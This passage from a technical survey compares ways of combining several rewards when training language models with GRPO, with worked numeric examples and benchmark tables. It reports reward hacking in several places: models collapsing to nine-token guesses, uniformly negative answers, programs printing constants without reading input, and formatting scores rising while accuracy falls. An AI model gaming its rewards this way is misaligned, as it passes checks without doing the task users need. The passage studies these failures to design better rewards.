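| Fast | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Fast | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| No-op | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| No-op | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

With the brevity reward, both models ended up writing about nine tokens per answer, which was only enough to fill the answer template with a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model replied "1". The correct answer is 4, which the model trained on correctness alone reached in 205 tokens. The larger model still did better than before training, probably because the untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, and many of them would have been cut off.

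With the negative reward, at least 99.9% of final answers were negative. Some responses contained a sentence of apparent reasoning with a negative number attached. On the programming tasks, the models wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input. Under the no-op reward, 98% of the smaller model's programs exited within 3 milliseconds, up from 64% before training.

The all-or-nothing reward did no better on brevity, scoring 0.142 and 0.219. Before training, fewer than 1% of the models' answers were both short and correct. A bare guess was right 12.5% of the time on the smaller model and 20.5% on the larger, so guessing raised the reward a great deal. TAG's answers were both short and correct 16.4% and 33.2% of the time, which means guessing was not the best available policy even under that reward. Withholding partial credit did not stop the policy from settling on guessing,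 which sometimes earns full credit by luck.

Penalizing the models for drifting from the original model didn't help either. With a low penalty they still collapsed, and with a high penalty they barely learned.

Not every run ended in collapse. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to nine-token answers early in training, then recovered and oscillated, finishing with an accuracy of 0.579, against 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. With the negative reward, it kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, then dropped to 0.044. The simplified model allows for this kind of late collapse.

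Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the average with a 128-token limit, kept its accuracy at 0.55 or more by fitting its reasoning into the limit. When the same model was trained on a second rule, a "soft AND", its accuracy collapsed to below 0.30. The two rules give GRPO exactly the same advantages, so chance differences between the runs must have determined which one collapsed. The theorem doesn't account for this because it replaces every update with its expected value.

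### Why a smaller weight only delays the collapse

Giving the auxiliary reward less weight does not reliably prevent collapse. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative reward. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 when the model was trained on correctness alone. With a weight of 0.1, Qwen3-4B avoided collapse under the negative reward, where it scored 0.616, but not under the brevity reward, where it scored 0.213.

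This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group of four responses where none is correct and one is negative, only the negative response earns the auxiliary reward, which has weight w. The rewards are w, 0, 0 and 0, and the division cancels w. The negative response gets an advantage of 1.73 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001, the same as in the earlier group where one response beat three tied ones. The weight only has an effect in groups that contain a correct response, and on hard problems most groups contain none.

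In simulations of the model with η = 0, the largest safe auxiliary weight was 88% of the primary weight when ρ was 0.7. When ρ was 0.3, it was 21% if the policy already favoured the hard action. If the policy favoured the easy action, even 0.1% was unsafe. A training set that mixes easy and hard problems may therefore have no single weight that is safe for all of them. Scaling each reward separately within the group also failed in the experiments on mathematics and code.

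### Trust-Anchored Gating

TAG picks one reward as the anchor and pays for the others only when a response earns the anchor. If R is the anchor and R₁, …, Rₖ are the auxiliary rewards, the training reward is

R × (1 + λ₁R₁ + … + λₖRₖ) / (1 + λ₁ + … + λₖ)

where each λ sets the value of one auxiliary reward. With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only auxiliary reward and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. When every λ is 1, the formula is the gate from the earlier comparison of six rules, an average that drops to zero if the anchor fails.

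With the gate, the hard action now earns (1 − η)ρ / (1 + λ) more than the easy one. This difference is 0.405 when η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1. A second theorem shows that, if the anchor is the primary reward, GRPO's expected updates converge to the hard action from any starting policy, for any positive λ, as long as η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the original. They pick the reward that moved its copy least. They reason that a reward with a shortcut moves the model further because it pulls the model into behaviour it almost never showed before, such as giving the same negative answer to everything.

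The measure is reverse KL divergence per token, computed by sampling text from the trained copy and averaging how much more probable each token is under the copy than under the original. Forward KL is computed on text from the original model, which almost never produces the shortcut, so forward KL barely reflects the shortcut. On Qwen3-4B, forward KL was lower for brevity (0.15) than for correctness (0.68), so it would have picked brevity as the anchor. Reverse KL was lower for correctness (1.01) than for brevity (4.18), so it correctly picked correctness, as it did in every setting tested.

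On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, TAG reached an accuracy of 0.581, against 0.220 for the average. Its answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% shorter than the 310 under correctness-only training, which was more accurate at 0.634. The drop in accuracy was larger for the Llama models, which fell from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627 under TAG. The exact value of λ mattered little. On Qwen3-1.7B, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

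The gate also has a side effect that the headline scores don't show. On Qwen3-1.7B, about 39% of the answers under TAG were short and wrong, compared with about 7% under correctness-only training. TAG gives such answers no reward, so the model probably learns to be brief on problems it can solve and then does the same on problems it can't. This fits with *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), which reports that adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, even though the usual formula gives wrong answers zero reward.

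Other work has found it useful to gate auxiliary rewards on correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent whose summed reward caused problems until its developers scaled the rewards for well-sourced and economical searches by the correctness of the answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared giving a length reward only for correct answers with giving it for all answers, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the gated version averaged 63.3% accuracy with 2,710 tokens per answer, and the ungated version averaged 60.2% with 4,658. The ungated reward left answers almost as long as the untrained model's 4,765 tokens instead of producing short guesses, so an easy auxiliary reward doesn't always take over.

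A gate has drawbacks both when the model is weak and when it is strong. When every response in a group fails the anchor, the gate hides any other differences between them. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this lost information as the main drawback of gating. When every response passes, only the auxiliary reward separates them, as *CONCUR* (2026) points out. If all four answers in a group are correct and only one is brief, the brief one gets an advantage of 1.73 for any positive λ, for the same reason that a small weight fails.

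### Does this carry over to instructions?

Training on constraints often weights them equally. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, applies GRPO to the plain average of all the constraints that code can check. But Li and colleagues' assumption about the actions may not carry over to this kind of training. In their model, switching from the easy action to the hard one raises the chance of the primary reward by (1 − η)ρ and lowers the chance of the auxiliary reward by 1 − η. Since ρ is below 1, the loss is always larger than the gain.

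Many constraints conflict less than those in the newsletter example, where the average penalised careful reading only because the formatting score fell by more than the risk score rose. The theorem is a concern in cases like that one, which are most likely with strict length limits or many formatting rules.

The closest test on instructions is in *LIFT*, where Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the training constraints published by Pyatkin and colleagues. The model's median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 while the reward reached its maximum. These short answers resemble the few-token guesses in mathematics, but averaging didn't cause them. The model got the full reward only when its answer met every constraint, and nothing in the reward measured whether the answer fulfilled the request.

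When Goldstein and colleagues instead used a plain average of checkable constraints and judged constraints about content, the answers didn't get shorter. Training under this symmetric rule did not collapse, on constraints that a response can mostly satisfy together. However, the prompts also covered different topics, and a model could neglect individual hard constraints without writing shorter answers.

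Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, who also trained on averages, found gains mainly in format, punctuation and length, where scores came close to the maximum. Gains were limited on constraints that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language. These results show uneven progress but not the fall in the hard reward that Li and colleagues saw. A model that lacked the knowledge would produce the same pattern.

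Applying TAG to instructions is difficult because an instruction with ten constraints may have no natural anchor. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for a separate training run for each reward. An instruction may also have several hard constraints. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with many constraints, 14 models satisfied only 37.5% of individual constraints on average. If a constraint with that success rate were used as a gate, five in eight responses would receive zero reward.

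The test for choosing the anchor could also pick the wrong constraint. In the three-action model, a copy trained fully on one reward drifts by −log p, where p is the original probability of the behaviour that the reward favours. Suppose the same relation held for constraints. If the model already kept a word limit 95% of the time and named the right risk 20% of the time, training on the word limit would cause a drift of 0.05 and training on the risk would cause a drift of 1.6, so the test would make the word limit the anchor. The test worked in mathematics because the easy rewards required behaviour that the model rarely showed, but many constraints are easy because the model already meets them.

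Even with the right anchor, the formula still averages the scores for everything else. A newsletter note that names the chlorine leak passes the gate, and then correct lowercase and the right closing phrase can make up for a missing explanation.

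## Adjusting weights and normalising each reward separately

Trust-Anchored Gating works only when one reward can serve as the anchor. Other methods need no anchor and try to balance the parts of the reward. Most of them still add the parts together but change the weight or scale of each. One replaces the single reward number with a partial ranking of the responses and trains on that.

### Weights that change during training

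With three equally weighted rewards, a response that earns only the first gets the same total as one that earns only the third. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this profile aliasing, where a profile is the list of a response's separate scores. They argue that the harm builds up during training because the easy rewards improve first, responses that earn only those rewards fill GRPO's groups, and correct responses become too rare to be reinforced.

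They observed this while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for correctness, layout and length. The layout reward required the reasoning in one marked block and the answer in the next. The length reward was given in full up to 2,800 tokens and was zero at 3,000. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Layout and length together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The responses also became much shorter, although 2,800 tokens is a generous limit. A quick guess is probably the surest way to complete the layout before the cutoff.

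Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each of K rewards it tracks a running mean μᵢ, a standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the mean, Δᵢ. With μ̄ as the mean of all the μᵢ, it computes three signals:

- Sᵢ = softplus(kₛ(μ̄ − μᵢ)), which is large when a reward lags behind the others.
- Vᵢ = 1 + λσᵢ/μᵢ, which is large when its scores vary a lot relative to their mean.
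- Pᵢ = softplus(−kₚΔᵢ), which is large when it is falling and small when it is improving.

Here softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that never goes below zero. The weight of reward i is K times its product SᵢVᵢPᵢ, divided by the sum of these products over all the rewards.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, layout 0.9 and length 1.0, and none is changing. With the default settings (λ = 1, kₛ = kₚ = 5), the weights are 2.78, 0.15 and 0.07. A wrong answer with the right layout and length then earns 0.22 instead of 2, and a correct answer with the wrong layout and length earns 2.78 instead of 1.

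The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and scored out of 100.

| Weights | Accuracy | Layout | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy doubled | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weighting does worse than either fixed scheme on the mean of the three scores, which is what equal weights optimise. It looks better only if accuracy matters most. The formula raises the weight of whichever reward lags behind, without measuring its importance. This helped the user in this task because the hardest reward was also the most important.

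The gain over the untrained model is also less certain than the gap between adaptive and fixed weights. The main results come from single runs. Two of the benchmarks contain only 83 and 30 distinct problems, each repeated 32 times, so one problem in the smaller set changes average accuracy by about 1.1 points. When Yuan and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, average accuracy ranged from 54.5, slightly below the untrained model's, to 60.7 with the default settings.

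They also trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. With equal fixed weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved its citation score from 48.4 to 63.7 but its correctness only from 37.1 to 38.4. In one example, the passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the response cited the right document and described a government department without naming him. Adaptive weights raised the citation score to 74.6 and correctness to 43.7. In a third task, a single reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tend to rise together, so there was little imbalance to correct, and balancing moved the average only from 78.9 to 79.5.

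### Normalising before adding

GRPO adds up the scores first and then normalises the total within the group. *GDPO* reverses the order, normalising each reward separately and then adding the results:

Aᵢ = w₁(rᵢ₁ − r̄₁)/s₁ + … + wₘ(rᵢₘ − r̄ₘ)/sₘ

where rᵢⱼ is the score of response i on reward j, and r̄ⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group. A last step rescales the advantages over the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

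*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order matters. Adding the rewards before normalising gives the same formula as normalising first, except that each weight wⱼ becomes wⱼsⱼ/s, where sⱼ is the standard deviation of reward j and s is that of the total. A constraint's influence then depends on how much the group's responses differ on it. Changing one weight also changes s, and so changes the influence of every other constraint. This is a particular problem for the paper's method, which adjusts the weights automatically. The developer sets a permitted rate of violations, such as 1%, and the weight on a constraint rises while the policy exceeds that rate and falls once it is below.

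Four notes for the residents' newsletter show what adding first can hide. The advantages in the last column are from before the batch rescaling.

| Note | Right risk | Lowercase | Closing phrase | Total | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.27 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
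| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Only A names the right risk, but GRPO on the total reward pushes A, C and D down equally hard. Normalising each reward separately before adding them pushes A down about half as hard as C and D, because a success that is rare in the group then counts for more. This method still favours B, the well-formatted note about the wrong risk.

If a share p of the responses in a group satisfies a constraint, the normalised advantages of passing and failing responses differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The difference is 2 when half the group passes and 4.13 when one response in 16 does. It is also 4.13 when 15 in 16 pass, so a rare failure on an easy constraint counts as much as a rare success on a hard one. Normalising therefore gives more influence to constraints that nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail.

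Normalising each reward separately also preserves how much better one response is than another. With two responses and two constraints, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the better response satisfies one or two more constraints than the other. *GDPO* gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second.

Normalising each reward separately still leaves some responses tied. The paper describes three responses that each have a total reward of 1, because two satisfy only the first constraint and the third satisfies only the second. It reports that its method gives them non-zero advantages. The advantages are non-zero for each constraint, at (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) for the first and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) for the second, but with equal weights they add up to zero for every response.

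The paper's closest experiment to instruction following is on tool calling, where a model must choose the right software function, fill in its parameters and write everything in a fixed format. Small Qwen2.5 models trained for 100 steps with a reward of 0 or 1 for format and a reward from −3 to 3 for correctness. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
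|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| 3B | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| 3B | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

The gains are consistent but small, and smaller for the larger model. Some of the benefit may come from putting the rewards on the same scale, since the correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's. Constraints with verdicts of 0 or 1 already share a scale, so separate normalisation helps them less.

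Li and colleagues found that normalising each reward separately does not reliably protect the hard reward. With this method, accuracy on Yuan and colleagues' mathematics task was 52.5, much better than plain GRPO's 37.5 but below the untrained model's 55.9.

Neither order of operations helps when every response in a group has identical verdicts, since all the advantages are then zero. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues add a second advantage that compares each response with a fixed midpoint instead of the group:

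δᵢ = 2√m (rᵢ − 0.5)

where m is the number of constraints and rᵢ the fraction satisfied. They limit the size of both advantages and mix them, with a weight of 0.2 on this one. On their own test set, this raised the share of fully compliant responses from 29.0% to 32.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 24.8% to 24.9% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The midpoint also has an unwelcome effect on compensation. If every note in a group names the wrong risk and satisfies the other three constraints, δ is +1 for all of them, and training reinforces the shared mistake.

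### Judge scores with unequal gaps

Criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence when a judge returns a degree of confidence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, score each criterion by the log probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the log probability that it answers "No". For criterion k, they define the gap Δₖ as the average score of responses that truly satisfy the criterion minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion with weight wₖ then has an effective weight of wₖΔₖ. With Mistral-7B as the judge, on a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the gaps averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

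Suppose that satisfying three equally weighted criteria raises the reward by 30, 10 and 10 respectively. A response that satisfies only the first gains 30, while one that satisfies the other two gains 20, so the response that meets fewer criteria gets the higher reward even though the judge has made no mistake.

Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores until every gap was equal, using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. This lowered the share of groups ranked in the correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%. They explain that a criterion with a small gap gets a large multiplier, which also magnifies the random variation in its scores.

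They had more success limiting extreme scores. Their method splits all the scores in a group into a low cluster and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median and lowers any score above the upper median to that one. No single criterion can then separate two responses by more than the distance between the medians. Clipping the scores this way brought the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. Replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised the share further, to 84.9% without clipping and 85.4% with it. When they trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, its WritingBench score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw scores and to 52.2 with the clipped ones, averaged over three runs.

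The ranking test is a limited measure of compensation because its "correct" order depends only on how many criteria each response satisfies. The test therefore places a response that passes two trivial criteria but fails the essential one above a response that passes only the essential one. Clipping brings the reward closer to the number of criteria satisfied.

### A penalty recalculated for each group

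Rewards for creative writing combine a quality score, which varies over a range, with constraints that a response either meets or breaks. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with X and stay within 15 words. The quality model scored a 16-word slogan at 9.0 and a compliant one at 8.9. Any fixed weight on the constraints will be too small for some groups of responses, so *RLMR* computes a new penalty for each group.

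A judge first checks whether each response satisfies all its constraints. Let n be the number of responses, k the number that break a constraint, v the highest quality score among those k, and γ a small margin. The method subtracts a penalty δ from every response that breaks a constraint, with

δ ≥ (nv + nγ − Σrᵢ) / (n − k)

where Σrᵢ is the sum of the original scores. This is the smallest penalty that leaves every violating response at least γ below the new mean, so that each gets a negative advantage.

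For example, suppose three responses score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a constraint. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so only the first response becomes more probable. With a fixed penalty of 2, the scores would be 8, 6 and 3, with a mean of 5.67, so training would reinforce the violation.

Liao and colleagues compared this with a plain average of the quality score and the constraint verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B, the full method, which includes the dynamic penalty, raised the WritingBench score from 7.13 to 7.93 out of 10, and the share of IFEval prompts with every constraint satisfied from 84.0% to 86.7%. Part of the WritingBench gain came from discarding groups that carry little information, such as those in which every response breaks a constraint. Without that filtering, the figures were 7.34 and 87.1%. The full method also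 beat the average on both measures for a 72-billion-parameter model. On ComplexBench, which has ordered and conditional constraints, it improved the scores of three of the four models and lowered the fourth's from 53.9% to 52.4%.

The judge gives a single verdict on all the constraints, so neither good prose nor meeting the other constraints can make up for breaking one any longer. The drawback is that breaking one constraint out of five gets the same penalty as breaking all five.

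### Ranking responses by Pareto order

A weighted sum sets how much gain on one constraint makes up for a loss on another. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid setting any such rate. In their method, one response dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a check that the other fails, the method leaves the pair unranked.

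In the earlier example of two notes, the one that named traffic noise and kept the formatting had verdicts (0, 1, 1, 1), and the one that named the chlorine leak had (1, 1, 0, 0). Neither dominates the other, so the Pareto order avoids the average's mistake of ranking the first higher, but it doesn't rank the second higher either.

To train on such a partial order, the method gives each response a score

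s = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability of response y under the policy, π_ref(y) its probability under a fixed reference model, and β a constant. A standard statistical model of rankings turns the scores into a probability for every complete ranking of the group. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the rankings that agree with the known comparisons and adjusts the policy to make that sum larger. Suppose that three responses have verdicts (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The only known comparison is that the first beats the third, and three complete rankings agree with it. Their probabilities add up to

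e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₃))

The second response drops out of the formula, so training neither rewards nor punishes it in this group.

In a small test, a simple policy filled in the blanks of a program that must print "Fizz", "Buzz" or "FizzBuzz" for numbers divisible by the first of two divisors, the second, or both. Each of 60 input numbers was a separate check. With the divisors 3 and 11, training on the average of the checks reached a pass rate of 98.07%, but the program was right only 0.03% of the time on 33, the only input divisible by both. With Pareto ranking, it was right on 33 99.28% of the time. Failing one check in 60 lowers the average by less than 2 percentage points, even when that check is the only test of a branch of the task.

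The results on instructions are much closer together. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two sets of instructions with constraints that programs can check, MulDimIF and IFM5. MulDimIF has four levels of difficulty. IFM5 uses data from Pyatkin and colleagues and has one to five constraints per prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the response satisfied every constraint, with the standard deviation over three runs.

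| Training signal | MulDimIF | IFM5 | IFM5, five constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 57.3 | 27.1 | 3.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 19.8 ± 2.6 |
| Average | 89.1 ± 1.0 | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 20.5 ± 1.1 |
| GDPO | 88.6 ± 0.5 | 56.8 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 1.3 |
| Pareto ranking | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 26.2 ± 3.5 |

The all-or-nothing reward, the average and *GDPO* score within a point of one another on every benchmark, and runs vary by about that much. Training on any of them improved the model by about 30 points. The theorem on symmetric rules predicts a drift towards the easy reward, but these constraints seldom compete, and the average did at least as well as the all-or-nothing reward. Pareto ranking's lead of one point on MulDimIF could also be chance, but its lead of about four points on IFM5 is less likely to be.

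That lead may not come from the Pareto order alone, because the training objective changed too. In an experiment on short programs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 44.7% of problems. The same objective with responses ranked by their average pass rate solved 42.0%, and GRPO with advantages based on the Pareto order solved 40.5%. Both did worse than GRPO on the plain average (42.5%), so the combination seems to matter more than either part.

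The method's main weakness is that the policy learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another. This becomes more likely as instructions get longer. If two responses each satisfy each constraint independently with probability 0.5, one dominates the other 62.5% of the time with two constraints, but only 11% of the time with ten. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so about three would still be comparable with ten constraints.

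### Constraints that depend on one another

The close results on MulDimIF and IFM5 come from constraints that a program can check one at a time. When one constraint makes sense only if another holds, balancing can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose a policy names the right risk in 60% of its newsletter notes, passes the explanation check in 20%, and meets each of the two formatting constraints in 95%. AMRP would weight the explanation at 3.09, because it has the lowest pass rate, and naming the risk at 0.68. A note that clearly explains the wrong risk would then earn more than four times as much for its explanation as another note earns for naming the right risk.

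Pareto ranking has the same gap. If two perfectly formatted notes both give the wrong risk, but one explains it clearly and the other doesn't explain it at all, the first dominates the second. The method therefore treats the explanation as an improvement, although it is useless to the user.

*GDPO* tested both rescaling the rewards and making one depend on the other when it trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, the model scored 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after training with each reward normalised separately. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. When the length reward was given only for correct answers, accuracy rose to 53.3% with GRPO and 57.7% with separate normalisation. The share of answers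 over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% with separate normalisation, compared with 85.6% before training.

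## Rewards that follow the steps and branches of an instruction

Rewarding short answers only when they were correct helped in mathematics because the developers knew that correctness came first. The wording of an instruction often gives the same kind of information. "First do this, then that" puts constraints in order, and "if this, do that; otherwise, do something else" makes some constraints apply only in certain cases. A developer can build this structure into the reward, so that the model is rewarded for meeting a constraint only when that constraint matters.

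### How constraints combine

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, the paper that introduced ComplexBench, sorts instructions by the way their constraints fit together:

- In an "And" instruction, the response must satisfy all the constraints at once, such as summarising the news in bullet points and within 100 words.
- In a "Chain", the response must complete several tasks in order, each with its own constraints. One example asks for the year in which Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, then the background to the painting, then its impact.
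- In a "Selection", a condition decides which branch applies. For example, the response should describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise.
- Nested instructions put one of these structures inside another, such as a branch that contains a further condition.

The benchmark's developers read 300 everyday instructions and 300 from business and research users of a large chat service to see how common these structures are. The everyday instructions were fairly simple, while the professional ones also contained conditions and nested structures. *Test, then Route* (2026), a paper on how models carry out if–else rules, lists typical conditions from deployed software. In one example, the model must refuse requests for medical advice and answer everything else. In another, messages that mention a refund go to billing and the rest go to support.

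### What a flat average gets wrong

Suppose a user pastes in five quotes from builders and writes, "Choose the cheapest one, then explain what it covers, then draft an email accepting it." One response chooses the wrong quote, explains it accurately and drafts a polite acceptance. If a judge checks each task separately, this response gets (0, 1, 1), an average of 0.67. Another response chooses the right quote but explains it badly and leaves out the email, so it gets (1, 0, 0), an average of 0.33. The first response scores higher, even though a user who sends its email would hire the wrong builder.

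Branches cause a different error. Suppose an instruction asks for a description of a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The *Mona Lisa* shows no animal, so its description should be in Chinese. If the reward averages over both branches, a perfect response passes the constraint on Chinese, fails the one on English and scores 0.5. A response in English also scores 0.5, so the reward can't teach the policy which language is right. The low score does no harm by itself, because GRPO compares each response with the mean of its group.

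When a response can satisfy both branches, averaging their scores may even give a wrong response a higher reward than a correct one. *LsrIF* gives the example of an instruction to explain the code in a text if there is any, and to summarise the text otherwise. For a text without code, the correct response, which only summarises the text, scores 0.5. A response that also explains imaginary code could score 1, if the judge accepts the explanation.

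### How ComplexBench scores a failed step

ComplexBench avoids both errors by recording which constraints depend on which. Its developers wrote 5,306 yes-or-no questions for its instructions. Some ask about a single constraint and others about the structure, such as whether the response followed the right branch. If r_q is the verdict on question q, and Dep(q) is the set of questions it depends on, the final verdict is

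r′_q = r_q if every question in Dep(q) also got a yes, and 0 otherwise

In a Chain, the questions about each task depend on the questions about the previous task. In a Selection, the questions about a branch depend on whether the response chose that branch correctly. The benchmark score is the share of all questions whose final verdict is 1. Under this rule, the response that accepts the wrong quote gets no credit, and the one that only chooses the right quote gets a third of the credit.

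The developers tested the rule against human preferences on 500 pairs of responses, for which people marked one response as better or the pair as tied. Scores that used the dependencies matched the human judgments on 61.4% of pairs, compared with 57.4% for scores that ignored the dependencies, a gain of 20 pairs. When GPT-4 simply graded each response from 1 to 10, its grades matched on 51.2%.

The gain may be modest partly because tasks in a fixed order don't always depend on one another. A writer can get the date of the *Mona Lisa* wrong and still describe its impact well. ComplexBench would still fail the whole sequence, because its rule assumes that each later task in a Chain depends on the one before. The benchmark's own definition requires only that it *may* depend on it.

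The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.881 on And instructions, 0.766 on Chains, 0.765 on Selections and 0.675 on instructions that mixed Chains and Selections. Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule, since one early mistake in a Chain or Selection loses the points for several questions.

The people who wrote the two-branch instructions put the correct branch first about 70% of the time, so a model that ignored the condition and always followed the first branch would usually have been right. The developers rewrote the conditions until each position was correct equally often. A training set without the same correction would reward a policy for guessing the usual branch. The developers also grouped instructions that had the same branches but different conditions, and counted a group as correct only if the model got every version right. GPT-4 did this for 14.9% of the groups with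 nested conditions.

### Rewarding only the constraints that apply

*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* describes RAIF, a method from Tencent that trains models on sequences and conditions as well as simultaneous constraints. *Tulu 3* had trained only on the simultaneous kind, as the RAIF team points out. RAIF removes the constraints of any branch that doesn't apply and calls the rest active. If a response satisfies k of m active constraints, it earns

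+2 if k = m

k/m if k is between 0 and m

−2 if k = 0

A separate reward of +1 or −1 depends on whether the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the required blocks.

With four active constraints, the reward is −2, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 2, depending on how many are satisfied. The largest increase, 2.25, comes from satisfying one constraint instead of none, and the easiest constraint is enough. The second and third add 0.25 each, because the reward for partial success is the fraction of constraints satisfied. The last adds 1.25, so a response loses a lot by missing a single hard constraint.

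The formula handles branches but not sequences. It doesn't reduce the credit for a later step when an earlier one fails, so the response that accepts the wrong quote still scores 0.67, more than the one that only chooses the right quote.

The team generated about 13,000 instructions, roughly two thirds in Chinese and one third in English, and combined them with mathematics problems for training. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's ComplexBench scores in percent.

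| Type of instruction | Untrained | RAIF |
|---|---|---|
| And | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Chain | 71.0 | 76.2 |
| Selection | 65.7 | 69.2 |
| Selection and Chain together | 62.7 | 63.0 |
| All | 74.5 | 77.4 |

The biggest gain was on Chains, for which the reward has no special rule. This suggests something other than the reward's structure was responsible. The team's other tests support this. When the model had to reason before answering, it scored 72.0 before training. Training on the new instructions alone lowered the score to 63.9, training on mathematics alone raised it to 73.8, and an equal mix of the two raised it to 77.4. Training on mathematics may have taught the model to reason at length, which would help it work through an instruction with many parts.

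The RAIF team also expected some reward hacking, with responses that satisfy the constraints but read badly. To counter it, they had the model imitate good answers, mostly written by a stronger model, while it trained on the reward. Without the imitation, the ComplexBench score was 75.6 instead of 77.4, so imitation helped the model follow instructions, but the score doesn't measure how well the responses read.

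In one case, training also cut Llama-3.1-8B's ComplexBench score from 69.1 to 2.7. The team attributes this to the model reasoning endlessly without ever settling into the required format.

### A separate rule for each structure

*LsrIF*, a method from Fudan University and Ant Group, goes further than RAIF by reducing the credit for steps that follow a failure. It has one rule for each kind of structure:

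- Parallel constraints, the kind ComplexBench calls And, earn the plain average of their verdicts.
- In a sequence, each failed step multiplies the credit for every later step by a decay factor λ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The reward is the average of the credits after this discount.
- In a conditional instruction, only the branch that applies earns credit.

For a sequence with verdicts r₁, …, rₘ, the credit for step i is

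r′ᵢ = rᵢ × λ^(number of failed steps before i)

At λ = 1 this would be the plain average. At λ = 0, one failure cancels the credit for everything after it, as in ComplexBench. *LsrIF* sets λ at 0.5, so each failure halves the credit for later steps. The table shows the three versions applied to the instruction about builders' quotes.

| Steps passed | Average | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
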